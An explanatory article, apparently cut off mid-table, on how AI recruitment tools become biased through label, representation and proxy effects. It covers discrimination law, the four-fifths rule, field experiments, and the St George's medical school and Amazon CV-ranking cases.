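# Algorithmic bias in AI recruitment tools: representation bias, confirmation bias and proxy discrimination

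## How hiring tools learn from past decisions, and three ways they become biased

Algorithmic bias in recruitment occurs when software that scores, ranks or rejects job applicants causes or perpetuates a systematic disadvantage for some groups. Much of this software learns from an employer's past hiring decisions. If recruiters turned down qualified women or qualified Black applicants, a program that imitates those recruiters will tend to do the same, faster and on every application. Most concern is about protected characteristics, which are traits on which the law forbids discrimination, such as race, sex, age or disability.

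Much of the bias in hiring tools comes from three mechanisms. Representation bias arises when a program has too little data on some groups. Confirmation bias arises when decisions produce or select their own supporting evidence. Proxy discrimination arises when neutral-looking facts, such as a postcode or a university, stand in for race or sex. The remedies differ. Recording more speakers may fix a speech recogniser that fails on an accent, but it does not stop a model from marking down applicants from certain postcodes.

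The share of employers using such tools depends on which uses are counted. SHRM, the American professional body for human-resources staff, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. Of 1,908 respondents (the method note gives 1,722), 27% worked in organisations that used AI in recruiting, and 39% in organisations that used it anywhere in human resources. Among employers with at least 5,000 staff, 60% used it somewhere in human resources. SHRM did not weight its sample, and its count includes tasks such as interview scheduling and CV parsing, so the share of employers that let software score people is presumably below 27%. *Fairness in AI-Driven Recruitment* (Mujtaba and Mahapatra, 2024) repeats a figure of 88% of organisations worldwide for 2019, which is hard to reconcile with 27% of American ones six years later.

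### One application, from advert to decision

Nadia Rahman is an invented applicant who wants to be a claims analyst at a large insurer. She is 43, grew up in Bangladesh and has a degree from a university in east London. She worked in insurance claims for nine years, then stopped for three years to raise her children. She lives in a postcode where most of her neighbours are also of South Asian descent.

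Nadia first has to hear about the job. Online platforms choose who sees an advert, usually by predicting who will click. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, a survey of the field by Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues (2025), cites several studies in which this optimisation skewed the audience to match gender and race stereotypes about the job, even though the advertisers had designed neutral campaigns. Nadia may therefore never see the vacancy, even though nobody has rejected her.

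Suppose she does see it, and sends her CV. The application form asks a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether she has the right to work in the country, and a wrong answer ends the application under a fixed rule that involves no learning. A parser then breaks the CV into fields (employers, dates, qualifications) and a model turns the fields into a score. If the insurer has set a minimum score, everyone below it gets an automatic refusal. If it has only asked for a ranking, the effect can be much the same. An average posting draws more than 100 candidates, according to Fabris and colleagues. A recruiter who starts at the top of the list may stop long before number 80, and no record will show that this candidate was rejected because of the software's ranking.

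Nadia then does a recorded interview, answering set questions on her own camera without an interviewer. Software transcribes her speech, and a model scores each answer from her words, tone of voice and, in some products, facial expressions. A cut-off may apply here too.

Finally, a recruiter or manager looks at the remaining candidates, often with their scores beside their names, and picks some to meet. Employers tend to describe this as the stage where a human decides, which is true only for the candidates whom the earlier stages did not remove.

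The insurer will later rate the performance of the people it hires and record how long they stay. It can use these records to train the next version of the model, so the results of one hiring round can influence later ones.

### What the model learns, and from what

Training data are the past examples a model learns from. The insurer's training data might be a spreadsheet with 20,000 rows, one for each earlier applicant. Most columns hold features, the facts the model may use, such as years of experience, type of degree, months out of work and particular words in the CV. The last column holds the label, the outcome the model has to predict, such as "was interviewed" or "was hired".

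During training, the program gives each feature a weight, computes a score for every past applicant, compares the scores with the labels, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the total error. After many rounds of this, the scores fit the labels about as well as the features allow. The finished model is a function *f* that turns a new applicant's features *x* into a score *f*(*x*), say between 0 and 1. The employer chooses a cut-off *t* and advances everyone for whom *f*(*x*) is at least *t*. If Nadia scores 0.58, she is rejected with a cut-off of 0.65 but would advance with a cut-off of 0.55.

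The cut-off is a business decision, usually based on how many interviews the insurer can afford, but it also affects fairness. If two groups' average scores differ slightly, their pass rates will be nearly equal under a lenient cut-off and quite unequal under a strict one. The same model can therefore look harmless at an employer with a lenient cut-off and discriminatory at one with a strict cut-off.

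Nothing in the procedure checks whether the old decisions were right. A label such as "was interviewed" records what a recruiter did, so a model that predicts it perfectly reproduces the recruiter's decisions, right or wrong. Employers can choose other labels, but these bring their own problems, even when they sound objective. Mujtaba and Mahapatra give the example of tenure, the time a person stays in the job. If women left the company sooner in the past, a model that predicts tenure will rank women lower. Fabris and colleagues add that some people probably left early because of harassment and discrimination at work, which women, Black workers and disabled workers experience more often. In that case, the model ranks new applicants lower because of how colleagues treated earlier employees, even though the tenure data are accurate.

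A general large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text, can judge a CV without the insurer's records. The employer gives it a written instruction instead. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) used a typical one. They told each model to act as a hiring manager, gave it a job posting and one candidate's profile, and required a one-word answer, yes or no, on whether to advance the candidate to a phone screen. This set-up has no spreadsheet of old decisions and no numerical cut-off.

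A general LLM can bring in associations from the text its makers used and the effects of any tuning they did afterwards, but not the insurer's own history of discrimination. An auditor with access to the insurer's spreadsheet can look for the source of a bias in the rows. With a general LLM, the auditor can usually only submit test CVs and study the answers, and must start again when the vendor brings in a newer model. An employer can also combine the two types by training an LLM further on past decisions, in which case both those decisions and the LLM's earlier training matter.

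### Four kinds of bias in Nadia's case

Label bias is a more basic fault that underlies the three mechanisms. It is error in the labels that arises because past decision-makers treated groups differently. If the insurer's recruiters spent years passing over people with South Asian names whose CVs were as good as those of the people they interviewed, those applicants' rows are labelled "not interviewed". The model fits its weights to those rows, which lowers Nadia's score. Adding another 20,000 rows from the same recruiters would not help, because the new rows would contain the same error.

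Representation bias occurs when a model performs worse for a group because its training data has too few examples of that group, or unrepresentative ones. This can happen even when every label is correct. If only 60 of the 20,000 past applicants had returned to work after three years at home, the model has very little data for estimating how such people perform, and its scores for them will be erratic. In interviews, a speech recogniser trained on few Bangladeshi speakers will garble some of Nadia's sentences, and the scoring model then grades an answer she did not give. Fabris and colleagues warn about building ready-made language and vision tools into hiring products, since such tools often work less well for minorities. Errors from thin data can in principle favour an applicant, but a garbled transcript seldom does.

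Proxy discrimination works through proxies, which are permitted variables that carry information about a protected characteristic. To avoid bias, the insurer deletes names, sex and ethnicity from the spreadsheet, but it leaves in the postcode, the university, the three-year gap and the line that lists Bengali among Nadia's languages. If people from her postcode got fewer interviews in the past, the postcode helps to predict the label, and training gives it a negative weight. The bias in this example started with the recruiters, and the postcode carried it into the model despite the deletion. This is how label bias and proxy discrimination often occur together. Some proxies are also real qualifications. Bengali is useful to an insurer with Bengali-speaking customers, and deleting every variable that correlates with ethnicity would remove that information too.

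In psychology, confirmation bias means favouring, collecting or recording evidence that supports an existing belief. Writers on hiring use the term loosely. Mujtaba and Mahapatra, for instance, apply it to interviewers who make up their minds within the first few minutes of meeting a candidate. That is a snap judgement, which becomes confirmation bias if the interviewer spends the rest of the interview looking for reasons to keep it. Writers also use the term for feedback loops in software, which don't require anyone to believe anything. The term therefore covers at least three separate things, which happen at different points in Nadia's application.

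Confirmation bias can arise before the model exists. A recruiter who believes that mothers returning to work lack commitment reads a career gap as proof, notes "motivation doubtful" and declines to interview the candidate. The recruiter's belief then enters the training data as a label, where it looks like any other label bias and differs only in its cause.

Another is selective feedback: the employer learns outcomes only for the applicants it selected. If the insurer turns Nadia down, it will never find out that she would have been good at the job, and its records will show only how the people it hired turned out. This can happen without any prejudice, so some would not call it confirmation bias, but it has the same effect, in that the system gathers only evidence that cannot contradict its rejections.

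The remaining form, confirmation bias, comes from the human reviewer. The score is meant to check the reviewer's judgement, but he can use it to justify what he already thinks. Suppose a manager doubts that Nadia will fit in. If the software scores her 58 out of 100, he takes the score as support for his view. If it scores her 85, he might decide that the software overrates degrees.

Automation bias, which is easy to confuse with confirmation bias, means deferring to a machine's recommendation whether or not it matches one's own belief. A manager with automation bias who liked Nadia's CV would reject her after seeing her score of 58. The two biases can be told apart when the score conflicts with the person's prior opinion, because someone with confirmation bias disregards the score while someone with automation bias follows it. When the score and opinion agree, both biases lead to the same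 decision, so an observer cannot tell which one influenced it.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

Lawyers classify bias differently than computer scientists do. They ask whether an employer used a protected characteristic itself or a neutral rule that had an unequal effect.

In Great Britain, the *Equality Act 2010* defines both direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than others because of a protected characteristic. A program that subtracted points from applicants for being women would be a clear example. An employer cannot defend direct discrimination by showing that it was useful, unless the characteristic is age. Indirect discrimination involves a "provision, criterion or practice" that the employer applies to everybody. The practice is unlawful if it puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage,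 the claimant suffers that disadvantage, and the employer cannot show that the practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The European Union's equality directives make the same distinction in very similar words, and require the means to be appropriate and necessary.

That last condition is the justification step, and it will decide many disputes about software. Suppose the insurer's model in effect rejects anyone who has been out of work for more than two years. This disadvantages women more, because they more often stop work to care for children. The insurer may answer that claims analysts need current knowledge of the rules, which is a legitimate aim. But a two-year limit may not be a proportionate way to achieve it, since a twenty-minute test would measure that knowledge directly.

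US law similarly distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, and other statutes cover age and disability. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of such a characteristic. An employer who guesses at a person's productivity from group averages commits it, even without disliking the group. Disparate impact, the closest US equivalent to indirect discrimination, concerns neutral practices that fall more heavily on a protected group. In a disparate impact claim, the claimant must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is "job-related and consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer as well with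 less disparity, and that the employer refused to adopt.

The employer's part of this test is now in dispute. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice to the rest of the federal government, told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, that the agency's reading of disparate impact is unconstitutional. According to the Justice Department's summary, that reading exposed employers to liability for unequal outcomes regardless of their likely intent, and so pushed them to discriminate by race themselves. The opinion, which the law blog Religion Clause (2026) quotes at length, treats hiring practices as job-related from the start and allows liability only for "irrational or arbitrary" ones with no plausible link to the job. This would make hiring software much harder to challenge, because almost any score that a vendor has fitted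 to past hires has some plausible link to the job.

Former leaders of the federal equal-employment agencies have criticized the opinion. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, they argue that the Supreme Court has for many years treated the rules on disparate treatment and disparate impact as enforceable side by side, while the opinion relies on a concurrence that Justice Scalia wrote alone. The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind the courts. Disparate impact is also written into the statute, so applicants can still sue employers under it even if the EEOC stops doing so.

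### The impact ratio

The impact ratio measures disparity between groups. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who pass a stage, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the insurer's CV screen passes 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.3, and the impact ratio for women is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.

Under the four-fifths rule used in the United States, a ratio below 0.8 counts as a sign of adverse impact, so the insurer's 0.6 would call for an explanation. This is a rule of thumb, and an employer with a ratio of 0.6 may be able to justify its test, while one with 0.85 may still lose in court. With a dozen applicants, a single decision can move the ratio across the 0.8 line. The ratio also doesn't show which mechanism produced the gap.

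The rule comes from the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978), which also explain how employers can show that a test is job-related. The EEOC plans to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines. National Law Review reported that the regulatory agenda projected final action in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises employers to keep monitoring their selection rates anyway, because liability for disparate impact will outlast the guidelines.

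### How people choose when the CVs match

These numbers mean little unless we know how recruiters behave on their own. The best evidence comes from field experiments in which researchers send employers fictitious applications with equivalent qualifications and assign the names at random, so they can attribute differences in replies to the names.

The best-known of these studies is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). Between July 2001 and May 2002, they sent 4,870 CVs in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job adverts in Boston and Chicago. CVs with distinctively white names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with distinctively African-American names. A white name raised the callback rate about as much as eight more years of experience. A stronger CV raised the rate for white names from 8.5% to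 10.8%, but for African-American names only from 6.2% to 6.7%, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), repeated the exercise on a far larger scale. They sent 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 very large companies, usually eight per job. They sent them in pairs, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively white name. Within 30 days employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points that remained when the researchers controlled for other traits of the application. Men and women did equally well on average, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

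The racial gap also varied widely between companies. The most discriminatory fifth accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost, and the researchers identified with high confidence 23 companies that discriminated. Software that learns from its own employer's records could therefore pick up much more racial bias at one of those 23 companies than at a company that discriminated less.

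The callback rates in the Boston and Chicago experiment give an impact ratio of 0.67, which fails the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. The contact rates in the experiment at the 108 companies give a ratio of 0.92, which passes, although a gap that size in such a large sample would almost never occur by chance.

The newer figures may not be a purely human baseline, because the applications went in through the companies' own hiring websites, some of which may have used software to screen them before any person looked. Kline and colleagues found that the gaps varied little among the outside firms that run such websites, and concluded that screening algorithms are unlikely to explain why some employers discriminate more than others. That comparison would not reveal software that added the same small bias everywhere. The CVs faxed in 2001 are a clearer record of how people decide without software,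 though they cover only two cities and the labour market of 25 years ago.

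## St George's Hospital Medical School: a program fitted to biased selectors

One of the earliest documented cases of a biased selection program comes from St George's Hospital Medical School in London, which in the early 1980s let a computer decide which applicants to interview. The case concerned student admissions, but like a large employer, the school had far more applicants than places. Lowry and Macpherson (1988), in the British Medical Journal editorial *A Blot on the Profession*, reported about 2,000 applicants a year for 150 places. The school interviewed roughly a quarter of them and made offers to about 70% of those it interviewed, so most of the applicants it rejected never had an interview.

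### How the program imitated the panel

Geoffrey Franglen, the school's vice-dean, was one of the assessors who read the forms. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he studied how he and his colleagues chose applicants, then wrote a program to mimic them, hoping to save time and remove inconsistencies between assessors. In 1979 the program and the human assessors both graded that year's applicants, and they agreed 90 to 95% of the time. (Lowry and Macpherson call this figure a correlation, which is a different statistic.) By 1982 the program did all the initial screening.

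*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes the old admission files as the program's training data. That is right in substance, although Franglen seems to have fitted the program to them by hand. He analysed the staff's choices and kept modifying the program until its grades matched theirs. Modern training software does this fitting automatically. The labels at St George's, meaning the grades the program was fitted to, were the panel's gradings.

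The national application form did not ask about race, so the school deduced it from surname and place of birth, and the program treated each applicant as either "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian". Surname and birthplace were therefore proxies, but unlike the postcode in the insurer's model, they determined the value of an explicit race variable with its own weight.

The program penalised applicants 15 points for having a non-European name and about three on average for being a woman, according to IEEE Spectrum. The magazine describes these points as taken off, but a lecturer who saw the program running said a high score was bad, in which case they must have been added. Either way, the penalties mattered most for applicants near the cut-off. Suppose the school interviewed everyone who scored 30 or less. The name penalty would not change the outcome for a man whose record was worth 10 points, who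 would be interviewed, or 40, who would be refused. But a man on 20 would be interviewed if the program treated him as Caucasian and refused, with a score of 35, if it did not.

### Nineteen points or thirty-seven

The lecturer was Joe Collier, who had worked on discrimination in medicine for years. He had noticed a handwritten number on the forms of the students he interviewed, and suspected it determined who got an interview. In a blog post more than thirty years later, Collier recalls writing four letters to the dean about how the school selected its students. He got one reply, which did not address his concerns.

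In November 1986 Collier happened to pass an open door and saw William Evans, a junior administrator, typing application forms into the program. The screen had questions about the applicant's gender and ethnicity. Collier asked Evans to make the applicant on the screen male and Caucasian, and the program gave a score of 19. He then asked Evans to change the applicant to female and non-Caucasian, and the score rose to 37. Evans told him that the school would interview the first and reject the second. The 18-point difference equals the sum of the two penalties that IEEE Spectrum reports.

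Franglen came in during this conversation. When Collier told him the program was illegal and had to stop, Franglen replied, "It used to be worse." Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke, a psychiatrist and fellow senior lecturer, then reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced the Race Relations Act 1976.

The Commission published its report on 25 February 1988, and the school accepted that the allegations were proven, according to a ministerial answer in Parliament (Hansard, 1988). The Commission found direct discrimination on racial grounds. Lowry and Macpherson report that as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants each year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or race. Younge (1995), in *Figure it out*, also gives the figure of 60, but for non-Caucasian applicants in a single year.

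The penalty for race could hurt only non-Caucasian applicants. Nobody kept a count of them, but if there were 300, 60 lost interviews would be one in five. Among all 2,000 applicants the share is 3%, and Franglen had assured an internal review that the effect of these rules was marginal.

The Commission could have served a formal notice on the school but chose not to. St George's had cooperated with the inquiry. It scrapped the program, tried to contact people it might have wronged, and offered places to three applicants it had rejected. In 2021 the school, by then called St George's, University of London, acknowledged in its *Anti Racism Statement of Commitment* that it had been "actively discriminating on the basis of race" as recently as the late 1980s.

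### What 95% agreement measures

The 1979 test convinced the school's administrators that the program could replace the human selectors. It showed that the program imitated the panel well, but it did not measure whether the panel had chosen the right people.

An invented example shows how much the two can differ. A school has 200 applicants, 100 with European names and 100 with other names, and 40 in each group would make good doctors. The panel selects every suitable applicant with a European name but rejects half of the suitable applicants in the other group. The school then fits a program to the panel's decisions, and the program rejects five more people in each group than the panel did.

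| | European names | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Suitable applicants | 40 | 40 |
| Interviewed by the panel | 40 | 20 |
| Interviewed by the program | 35 | 15 |
| Suitable applicants the program refuses | 5 | 25 |

The program's decisions match the panel's for 190 of 200 people, so its accuracy measured against the panel is 95%. Yet it rejects 25 of the 40 suitable applicants with non-European names, against 5 of the 40 with European names. A perfect program would interview all 80 suitable applicants and nobody else. Its decisions would differ from the panel's for the 20 people the panel wrongly passed over, so its accuracy would be only 90%, and a school that picked the program with the higher accuracy would pick the discriminatory one.

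Let *a* be the share of applicants on whom the program and the panel disagree, and *b* the share the panel gets wrong. The program's true error rate can be anywhere from the difference between *a* and *b* to their sum. In the example, *a* is 5%, *b* is 10%, and the program is wrong about 15% of applicants, which is the worst case. Testing the program against the panel's decisions measures *a* but gives no information about *b*, so high accuracy against biased labels is not evidence that a program is fair.

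At St George's, a fair program and a discriminatory one could have matched the panel's interview decisions at rates within a few percentage points of each other. The school rejected about three-quarters of applicants on paper, so a program that rejected everybody would have agreed with the panel about 75% of the time. If the number of interviews was fixed, removing the penalties would have given interviews to at most 60 rejected applicants and taken them from the same number of others, changing at most 120 of 2,000 decisions, or 6%. If the panel had discriminated in the way the program did, the fair program would have agreed with it less often than the discriminatory one.

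Lowry and Macpherson instead concluded from the 90 to 95% figure that the program added no bias of its own and only reproduced what the selectors were already doing. The panel was very probably biased, since the program's rules came from the panel's choices. But the figure cannot show that the program added no bias, because it doesn't identify the applicants in the 5 to 10% of cases where the program and the panel disagreed. In the example above, the program agrees with the panel 95% of the time but worsens the disparity, lowering the impact ratio for applicants with non-European names from 0.5 (20 interviews against 40) to 0.43 (15 against 35).

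Franglen had wanted consistency, and replacing the panel may also have made the bias more consistent. If some assessors discriminated and others did not, an applicant with an African surname had some chance of a fair reader. After 1982, the program gave every such applicant the same penalty.

Measuring *b* requires a standard of merit that does not come from the decisions suspected of bias. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) uses an artificial one, based on real applications to a master's programme in public policy that admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. The researchers add a bias against one group to those scores, train models on the altered scores, and judge the applicants each model picks by the original scores. They concede that the original scores may also contain bias, but the method only needs a fixed point of comparison. St George's had no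 unaltered scores to compare against, and neither does an employer whose recruiters have always discriminated.

More files from the same panel would not have reduced the bias, as with the insurer's recruiters. In this way, label bias differs from an unbalanced applicant pool, such as the mostly male one that Amazon's CV-ranking model learned from.

### Why a good record hid the bias

St George's did not appear to exclude minorities. Burke and Collier surveyed the names of students who took their final examinations at 11 London medical schools from 1982 to 1984. According to Gulliver (2019), in *Psychiatrist who started a quiet revolution in medicine*, they checked names against photographs where they could and counted doubtful cases as European. At St George's, 12% of the names were non-European, one of the highest shares in London, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School.

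The 12% figure is a poor guide to the program because it mostly reflects the human panel's decisions. A medical degree takes about five years, so nearly all of those students must have applied before the program took over the screening in 1982.

Even an up-to-date figure would have been hard to interpret, because nobody knew how many people from minorities had applied. Suppose 18 of the school's 150 new students, or 12%, had non-European names. If 200 of the 2,000 applicants had such names, the school admitted 9% of them and 7.3% of everyone else, and appears to have favoured them. If 500 did, it admitted only 3.6% of them and 8.8% of everyone else, an impact ratio of about 0.41. Lowry and Macpherson also pointed out that the number of minority applicants was unknown, and noted the irony that protecting these applicants would require asking them to identify themselves.

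The government made a similar mistake in its response to the scandal. In the parliamentary answer about St George's, the minister said there was no general evidence of discrimination against women in higher education, and pointed out that women made up almost half of enrolments. That share is weak evidence about discrimination unless one also knows who applied and with what qualifications.

Students could also enter the school through clearing, the system British universities use to fill their remaining places once exam results are out. Younge reports that 37% of non-Caucasian entrants came this way, compared with 11% of Caucasian entrants. According to Younge, the school missed the problem because these candidates got the grades and entered through clearing. Applied to the 18 and 132 students above, the percentages put about 7 of the 18 in clearing and 15 of the 132. Students with non-European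 names would then be nearly a third of clearing entrants but only about 9% of those who came through ordinary selection, where the program was used. The overall figure of 12% hides this difference. Employers can miss bias in the same way if they check the make-up of their workforce but not the pass rate at each stage of hiring.

The school told the Commission that it did not know the program contained a racial element. That is hard to reconcile with Collier's account, in which Evans raised the matter in 1984 and his line manager told him to keep it confidential, in case Collier heard of it. Collier and IEEE Spectrum both mention an internal review but disagree about when it took place. Collier says that a senior committee examined the program before its formal adoption and saw nothing wrong with it. IEEE Spectrum places a review some years later, after staff had become worried about the lack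 of diversity, and reports that the reviewers did notice the rules about names and birthplaces. They accepted Franglen's assurance that these rules hardly mattered and came from past admissions data, which was the source of the bias.

### Why the program could be caught

IEEE Spectrum argues that discrimination was rampant in British universities at the time, and that St George's was found out only because it had written its discrimination into a program. Comparison with the other London schools supports this. Burke and Collier's survey gave grounds for suspecting several of them, some with far fewer minority students than St George's. But their assessors could always say that a particular candidate had seemed less promising, and a table of surnames could not disprove this.

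Collier needed only two scores for one application. The experiments with fictitious CVs described earlier also change only the group an applicant seems to belong to, but they need thousands of applications because employers' replies vary for many reasons and the effect of a name shows only in the average. A program with fixed weights always gives the same input the same score, so a single comparison shows the effect exactly. The Commission's investigators could also see the rule itself, so they did not have to infer the selectors' thinking from the results.

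This evidence had been available since at least 1982 to anyone who ran the program or read its rules. The Commission's main criticism of the staff was that many did not know what the program contained, and those who did know failed to report it. It recommended that everyone involved in computer-assisted selection should find out what the program does, that no one should have sole charge of any stage, and that the national application form should ask about racial origin. The admissions bodies for universities and polytechnics began monitoring home applicants by race in 1990.

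Reading the program's rules exposed the bias at St George's because one rule explicitly concerned race. If Franglen had left race out and fitted weights to dozens of other details on the form, some of those details might have imposed much of the same penalty, and Evans's screen would have had no ethnicity question for Collier to change.

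## Amazon's CV-ranking model: learning from mostly male applicants

Between 2014 and early 2017, Amazon built and then abandoned software that scored job applicants on the words in their CVs. It gave lower scores to CVs that contained the word "women's". Nobody had written a rule penalising women, as Franglen had at St George's, and the software apparently had no variable for sex. Reuters made the story public in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which drew on interviews with five people familiar with the project. No technical paper on the software exists, so every later account either repeats that article or speculates.

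### What Reuters reported

Amazon set up a team in Edinburgh, which grew to about a dozen people, to develop software that could search the web for people worth recruiting and rank the CVs it found. One of the five sources described the ideal as an engine that would take 100 CVs and return the best five, whom Amazon would hire. The software gave candidates one to five stars, much as shoppers rate products on Amazon's site.

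The team trained its models on CVs that Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men. It built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and taught each one to recognise about 50,000 terms from past CVs. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the scores for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down CVs with the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges, which the sources did not name. According to one source, the models also favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured".

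Amazon edited the models to make them neutral to these terms. The sources said the models could still sort candidates in some other discriminatory way. They also said the models often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, almost at random. Executives lost hope, and Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

It is unclear whether any woman was denied a job because of the software. The sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied solely on them. Amazon said the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that recruiters had looked at the recommendations. Both accounts can be true only if looking at a ranking while searching for new hires does not count as evaluating candidates. Nobody has published selection rates for men and women, so there is no impact ratio for this case.

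Some later accounts make stronger claims than Dastin's article. Fortune (2018) wrote that the team had decided it was impossible to stop the system from finding new ways to discriminate, whereas Dastin's sources had said only that there was no guarantee it would not. Mujtaba and Mahapatra write that Amazon discontinued the tool because it discriminated, but Amazon told Mashable that it had dealt with the sexism problem early on and had dropped the program because it did not return relevant candidates. Amazon had an interest in giving that answer, but the near-random results in Dastin's article partly support it, and a model can consistently penalise one word while also being useless at finding good engineers.

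Amazon kept working on automated hiring. Dastin reported that a new team in Edinburgh was trying again, this time with a focus on diversity. In December 2022, the recruitment trade publication ERE (2022) described a leaked memo about an Amazon tool called Automated Applicant Evaluation. Amazon says in an undated statement that, for some roles, machine learning moves candidates forward without waiting for a recruiter to read their CVs, and that recruiters review everyone else. It also says it monitors outcomes by gender and race, but gives no figures. Amazon now sells hiring software to other employers as well. AWS's *Amazon Connect Talent for AI-powered hiring (now available in Preview)* (2026) describes AI agents that interview and score candidates.

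### The unknown label

Dastin does not report which outcome the models learned to predict. The usual explanation, that the software learned to prefer men because most of the CVs came from men, is true for only some outcomes.

Suppose the label was "hired", and Amazon had hired 5% of its male applicants and 5% of its female applicants. A word that only indicates that the applicant is a woman would then not help predict the label, and training would leave its weight near zero, however few women had applied. The model would learn to penalise the word only if the records showed that women were hired less often than men with otherwise similar CVs. Prejudiced recruiters could have caused that difference, which would make it label bias.

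A shortage of women would be enough on its own to bias the models if they were trained to find CVs like those Amazon already had. The team wanted to find candidates on the web, so it might have trained the models to distinguish Amazon's own CVs from CVs in general. Suppose women wrote 10% of Amazon's CVs and 30% of the others, and one woman in ten used the word "women's". The word would then appear on 1% of Amazon's CVs and 3% of the others, so the models would score CVs lower for containing it. The ACLU, an American civil-liberties organisation, favoured this kind of explanation in 2018. It argued that software told to find CVs like those in its training data is "virtually guaranteed" to reproduce the existing workforce, and that few Amazon engineers had "presumably" attended the two women's colleges.

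Researchers have explained the model's bias in different ways. Mujtaba and Mahapatra blame the small number of women in the training data. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, blame biased hiring data and a model that could tell men's CVs from women's, and say both conditions are necessary. Either explanation could be right about Amazon, but Dastin's article does not establish which one is.

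### How a word gets a negative weight

The type of model is also unknown. The simplest kind that fits the description is a "bag of words" with logistic regression, one of the methods that De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, used to predict people's occupations from their online biographies. The program lists every word in its vocabulary and turns each CV into a row of ones and zeros, with a one for each word that appears. It ignores word order, so "women's chess club captain" becomes four separate ones. It then computes a score in two steps:

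*z* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

*f*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Each *x* is the one or zero for a word, each *w* is that word's weight, and *b* is a baseline that applies to every CV. The second step converts the total into a number between 0 and 1.

In an invented set of 1,000 past CVs, 40 contain the word "women's". Of those 40 applicants, 4 (10%) succeeded, compared with 192 (20%) of the other 960. Training starts with every word's weight at zero, so the model gives each CV the overall success rate of 19.6% and predicts about 8 successes among the 40. The training rule changes each word's weight in proportion to the actual minus the predicted successes among CVs containing that word. For "women's", this is about 4 − 8 = −4, so its weight goes down. Each round of training shrinks the difference, and the weight settles when the model predicts 4 successes.

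If no other word matters, the final weight is the difference between the two groups' log odds, ln(1/9) − ln(1/4), or about −0.81. A CV that would otherwise score 0.60 then scores 0.40 if it mentions the women's chess club.

This calculation does not use the word's meaning. If applicants who wrote "executed" succeeded more often than the model predicted, the same rule would give that verb a positive weight. The rule would also explain why, as Dastin reports, the models gave little weight to skills such as writing code. When nearly every applicant for a developer job lists the same programming languages, those languages cannot separate successful applicants from unsuccessful ones. Hobbies and habits of phrasing vary more between applicants, so the words that reflect them can help separate the two groups.

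Splitting the data among 500 models probably made matters worse. Some models may have had more terms than CVs to learn from, so a term that appeared on three CVs could get a large weight by chance. That might be one reason the recommendations were nearly random. Splitting the data would also have made the models hard to check, because with one weight per term, they would have had 25 million weights in total.

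### What happens when the word is removed

Suppose the team deletes "women's" and retrains the model. The model again predicts about 8 successes among those 40 applicants, while the records still show 4. If 30 of the 40 also mention softball, and few other applicants do, training now lowers the weight on "softball". Deleting "softball" moves the penalty to the next word that these women share. Setting the weight on "women's" to zero without retraining would also leave part of the penalty, since training tends to spread it over words that occur together.

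De-Arteaga and colleagues observed this in a collection of 397,340 real biographies covering 28 occupations. They trained models to predict each person's occupation, then did so again after deleting first names and words such as "she" and "Mr". The differences in accuracy between men and women shrank but did not disappear. After the deletion, one model, a neural network, relied more heavily on the word "women" for every occupation. Other models could still guess a person's sex from the remaining text 65.5% to 68.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

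CVs contain more clues to a person's sex. Parasurama and Sedoc used 709,000 CVs from eight American IT firms. They paired men with women who had the same level of degree and field of study and similar experience and skills, then trained models to tell the sexes apart. They measured success by AUROC, which is the chance that, given one random woman's CV and one random man's, a model rates the woman's as more likely to be a woman's. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

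| Removed from the CVs | Model | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Word weights | 0.85 |
| Names, email addresses and links | Word weights | 0.78 |
| Also gendered words such as "waitress" | Word weights | 0.75 |
| Also hobbies | Word weights | 0.75 |
| The same | Larger language model | 0.82 |
| Also the 1,000 most revealing terms | Larger language model | 0.78 |
| Also the 10,000 most revealing terms | Larger language model | 0.72 |
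| Also the 40,000 most revealing terms | Larger language model | 0.54 |

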